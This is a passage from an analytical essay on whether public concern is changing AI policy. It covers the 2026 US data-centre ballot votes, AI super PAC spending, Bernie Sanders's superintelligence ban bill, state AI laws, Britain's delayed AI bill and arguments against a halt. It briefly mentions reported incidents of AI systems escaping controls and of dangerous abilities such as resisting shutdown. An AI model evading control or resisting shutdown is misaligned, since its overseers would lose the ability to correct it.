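All three campaigns had majority support, so that can't explain why only one of them got the law it wanted. The British climate campaign had a bill that MPs could back, rival leaders who both stood to gain, and opponents with little reason to fight hard. The freeze campaign needed the agreement of a hostile government. The gun control campaign had a bill and followed a disaster, but it faced opponents who would vote on that issue alone. Three famous cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and studying forgotten campaigns might reveal different ones.

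AI meets some of the conditions for public concern to change policy, but not others. Concern about it crosses party lines, as climate concern did in Britain in 2006, and no large group of voters is attached to superintelligence the way gun owners are attached to guns. The committed opponents of a ban are mainly companies and investors, who have plenty of money but few votes. Public concern is therefore more likely to change policy on AI than on guns. But supporters of a halt don't vote on the issue either, so lobbyists could keep their influence over it. An international ban also faces the same problem as the nuclear freeze movement, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

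Nobody has experienced a disaster caused by superintelligence, and human extinction can't be a focusing event because no one would survive to respond to it. The climate campaign shows that legislators will sometimes act on a forecast. But by 2008 they had measurements of warming that had already happened, and reports from an official scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on what most climate scientists thought. AI researchers disagree much more about extinction.

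Smaller harms from AI may have to provide the kind of evidence that measured warming provided for climate change. Campaigners against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s could point to radioactive strontium in children's teeth, which gave parents a reason to oppose the tests without having to imagine a nuclear war. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty reduced fallout, but the countries moved their tests underground and the arms race continued. A law prompted by a visible harm from AI could likewise reduce that harm without addressing the larger risks.

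Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, is encouraged by how quickly British abolitionists changed the public's mind about slavery. But as Transformer points out, two decades passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, and slavery itself continued for about three more decades. The Big Ask campaign took only three and a half years, with both main parties trying to outdo each other. Campaigners who expect superintelligence before 2030 would have to match that pace in several countries at once.

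## What has public concern about AI changed so far?

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against the industry in 40 of them. These results show the effect of public concern more clearly than any other political outcome of 2025 or 2026, because in many of these towns voters made the rule themselves, without having to persuade a politician.

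### Forty votes against data centres

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 27 successful measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and 13 defeated proposals that would have supported building them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centres and other developments.

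Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centres. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 American homes, and five others banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Citizens, rather than elected officials, put more than half of the measures on the ballot through initiatives.

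The result of 40 out of 41 probably overstates opposition in a typical town, because towns usually vote on data centres when a company wants to build one there or angry residents have collected signatures. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters nationally, including most Republicans, also opposed having a data centre built in their community. Opposition had grown quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split. Jones (2026) found in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data centre by the following May.

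The opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution. Others mentioned noise and the land data centres take up. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that the most important factor in an April 2026 poll was whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better or worse place to live. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Newsweek that people in his focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Some suspected they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

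None of these objections has much to do with superintelligence. Someone who fears a higher water bill would object just as strongly to a data centre that stored holiday photographs, and might not mind one in another state that trained a dangerous AI model. The votes show that people will act against the AI industry when it affects where they live, but are weak evidence that they fear losing control of AI.

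In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues instead that voters want a pause on AI itself, and that the way to stop AI is to target the chips. Some evidence supports part of this. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, opposition to local data centres fell by a third when the alternative came with safety rules for AI, so some opponents did care about what the data centres are used for. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily also thinks that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres.

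But people also worry about unemployment and have long distrusted technology companies. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said that the voters he met felt the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about "any one very specific thing happening with AI". A pollster could test Krueger's claim by telling one random group that a building would train advanced AI and another that an otherwise identical building would store photographs. If the first group opposed it much more, that would be good evidence that people object to AI, though not necessarily to superintelligence.

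### How much did AI matter in the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races. Two polls of voters differed widely on how much AI mattered. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, while Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

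Both can be true, because a voter can consider data centres a major factor, along with prices, health care and immigration, but name prices when asked what decided her vote. NBC's exit polls also found that voters were most concerned about economics (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Some voters may count electricity bills as an economic issue, so the 1% may leave out people who voted partly because of data centres.

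An issue that decided how 1% of voters voted would change the result in only the closest races. If four-fifths of them backed one candidate and one-fifth backed the other, the first candidate's margin would grow by 0.6 percentage points. Still, when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Like Carol, they wanted something done about AI but had voted for other reasons.

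Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes two winners in Texas. The new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may soon cost the state $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a halt to construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat an opponent she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

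All four are Democrats, and Democrats did well that year for many reasons. To show that the issue helped them, an analyst would have to compare them with Democrats who ran in similar places and ignored data centres. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for Republicans. Critics of data centres also did well in the state elections of November 2025, but Fortune (2025) noted at the time that there were no exit polls to show whether the issue had driven votes.

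There is better evidence that the issue changed what politicians said before the election. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. He took their shifts as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen either campaign's private polling. If he is right, voters influenced both men, regardless of why Abbott lost and Shapiro won. But their promises were about taxes, electricity and construction, and a governor could keep all of them without slowing the development of superintelligence.

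### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic barred a nonprofit tied to Public First from spending its gifts on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

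The amounts in the table overlap, because the lines for single candidates are part of the larger totals.

| What the money was for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million | Stan |
| The two networks, in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| The two networks, for and against Alex Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, in the general election | About $10 million | Stan |
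| Leading the Future's groups, for Darline Graham in South Carolina | $4.8 million | Stan |

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million trying to defeat him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other counts differ, probably because they include different groups. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million for Bores.

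Bores came second. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have helped defeat an opponent without gaining an ally. Bores argued that the race had brought a minor issue to the forefront. The result might still discourage other politicians from sponsoring AI laws, since few could expect anyone to spend $15 million defending them.

Leading the Future then put most of its general election money into safe seats, which makes a network's record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this effect with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network similar to Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its overall win rate was therefore 91% (84 of 92), although it won little more than half of the races where its money might have mattered.

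By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Supporting likely winners is also a cheap way to win allies in Congress, so the networks might have avoided contested races anyway. But they also spent much less than in the primaries, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports.

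Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was not much better. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. The election showed that AI money can't easily overcome a bad year for a party, whether it comes from opponents or supporters of strict rules.

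### Bernie Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced on 3 September 2026 that he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. About two weeks later, he invited fellow senators to a briefing with experts. He also attended an AI conference with Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. On 23 September, he and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published their bill.

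Sanders announced the ban five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so neither that resignation nor the alarm that followed can explain his decision. He had been moving in this direction for months. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) begins its case for the halt with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. By September, his office was also citing recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped controls, as MeriTalk reports.

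Expert warnings and actual incidents therefore seem to have persuaded Sanders more than public opinion did, although he surely knew that AI companies were unpopular. ControlAI hopes for politicians like him, who take the warnings seriously and ask for a ban. But he was already a fierce critic of large corporations, so his views had to change less than those of most of his colleagues would.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a bill that would ban much more than its name suggests. An AI system would be illegal if it met either of the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

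Under this definition, the ban would cover even a system that only equalled humans, which most people in the field would call human-level AI. A company could also argue for years about what counts as a "broad range" of tasks and which humans to use for comparison. If a court compared AI with average people instead of experts, the ban might cover systems that already exist.

The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve companies that broke it, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States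 would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). He is another exception to the claim that people who work at AI companies doubt the danger.

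It is less clear that the briefing won over any senators. The summary names only Sanders and Casar, and Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that was struggling to agree on much weaker rules. Bills that don't pass lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders will have to introduce this one again. Democrats will then be in control, but many of them don't want to go nearly as far as Sanders. Mamo, for one, doesn't think America should ban the building of data centres, let alone advanced AI. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

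### Trump, Congress and the states

Trump is the best example of a politician whom public concern hasn't moved. Large majorities want AI regulated, and by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking for more oversight, but he resisted them all. On 22 September he told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", evidently meaning it as praise. Sanders thinks that Trump understands little of the issue and worries mainly about the economic effects of a slowdown.

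Opposition to data centres led Trump to defend the industry, as Levy (2026) describes in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. Trump was due to discuss AI safety with China's president, Xi Jinping, that September, but there is no evidence that public opinion put it on the agenda.

Congress has been a little more responsive, mostly on matters far from superintelligence. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Teenage victims had campaigned for it, Melania Trump supported it, and hardly anyone opposed it. The law fits the pattern of a visible harm leading to a narrow remedy. A limit on advanced AI would lack that kind of support because there are no victims yet to campaign for it, and its opponents are rich.

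In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Campaigners can fairly call this a defeat for the industry, and most voters would probably have approved. But governors and attorneys general from both parties had lobbied to keep their own powers, and child-safety groups and musicians wanted to protect particular state laws. We can't tell whether senators would have voted differently if the public had been indifferent. In December 2025, Trump pursued the same goal as the ban by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

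California and New York both enacted AI safety laws in 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, endorsed by Anthropic, that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Experts, companies and legislators shaped both laws, and neither followed a public campaign on the scale of Britain's Big Ask on climate change. Public support probably made the laws politically safer for the governors to sign.

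Politicians reacted faster after the warnings of September 2026. Cappelletti reports that possible presidential candidates for 2028 rushed to publish proposals on AI. Newsom ordered his officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan for regulation. Polls had hardly moved by then, so these politicians were probably reacting to the news coverage and guessing what voters would care about in two years. Public concern can affect policy before it shows up in any election if ambitious politicians expect it to grow.

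### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour promised binding AI rules in its 2024 election manifesto and, after winning, repeated the promise in that July's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws. It then kept postponing the bill. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. Most Britons support such rules and more than 100 politicians signed ControlAI's statement demanding them, but the government still hasn't legislated.

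Lobbying may be part of the reason. By one count, British ministers have held at least 530 meetings with AI firms and their allies, more than three times the number of politicians ControlAI had briefed by May 2026. Ministers also decide which government bills go before Parliament, while most of the politicians ControlAI met could only ask the government for a bill.

The count doesn't show that the meetings stopped the bill. Companies like Google and Microsoft also talk to ministers about tax, jobs, online safety and government contracts, and a broad definition of "allies" can greatly raise the total. A minister might have used some of the meetings to press a company on safety. But lists of official meetings usually leave out phone calls, messages and conversations with civil servants, which may include some of the most important lobbying. Better evidence would be a draft of the bill that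 changed after companies objected to it.

Burnham's call for international guardrails doesn't look like a response to the public either, since it came just after his talks with experts and the heads of AI companies. This is elite persuasion, partly by people who run the companies he wants to regulate.

### A few hundred people in the street

Protests about the dangers of advanced AI have been small. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a few hundred marched past AI companies' offices in the city in February 2026. The disarmament rally of 1982 may have been thousands of times larger. A few hundred committed people can still attract reporters and recruit volunteers, but a crowd that size would not convince a politician that voters were about to revolt. Nobody has shown that these protests changed a law or a company's plans.

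Opponents of data centres have also protested, including at Utah's state capitol in May 2026 (WYSU, 2026). Their big advantage is that they can often act locally. A few dozen neighbours can collect enough signatures to put a data centre to a vote, and a town can refuse permission to build. People who fear superintelligence have nothing similar to vote on, and their town councils can't do anything about it.

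### The case against acting on public fear

Some people think public concern has changed too little, but opponents of a halt worry that it will change too much. They argue that frightened voters push politicians to act quickly, which can result in a bad law that is very hard to repeal. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down several nuclear reactors and decided to close the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this cost billions of euros a year, mostly because power stations burned more fossil fuel and the air pollution killed people. The fear was sincere and the closures were popular, but closing the reactors probably did more harm than running them would have.

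These critics can point to many problems with the recent measures on AI. A ban on data centres also stops the ordinary computing that hospitals and banks depend on, and it takes jobs and tax revenue away from places that may badly need them. Sanders's definition of superintelligence could outlaw systems that nobody considers dangerous. If officials had to approve every advanced model, large companies might cope with the paperwork while their smaller rivals gave up.

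These are good objections to particular laws, but they don't show that every restriction would be harmful. A legislator could exempt ordinary computing or set a much higher threshold for superintelligence. Critics would answer that legislators rarely take such care when they write laws in a panic.

Cappelletti calls competition with China one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions. If the United States stops and China doesn't, the world may still get superintelligence, but from an authoritarian government that is harder to influence. Americans would then have given up their lead without becoming any safer. Even industry leaders who like the idea of slowing down say that others would have to slow down too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Hassabis said in January he would support a pause if he knew that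 other countries and companies were pausing too, and that Amodei made a similar statement in February.

Sanders replies that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev and that Trump could do the same with Xi. This answers the argument only if the American halt waits for an agreement, or if halting first makes an agreement more likely. According to its summary, his bill would require the government to seek agreements abroad, but wouldn't make the ban at home depend on them. But anyone who thinks superintelligence would escape its makers' control has less reason to care which country builds it, because the Chinese government would lose control of it too.

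Delay could also lead directly to deaths. Suppose advanced AI would lead to medicines that save a million people a year, and a halt postpones them by ten years. Ten million people who might have lived would die. They would die of ordinary diseases, whereas the danger the halt is meant to prevent may not exist.

Ten million is 0.125% of the eight billion people alive today, so if saving lives is all that counts, the halt is worth it only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of over 10% will think a reduction of that size is easy to achieve. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in 10,000 will think the halt is a terrible mistake. Someone who accepts the 10% but expects China to carry on may think so too.
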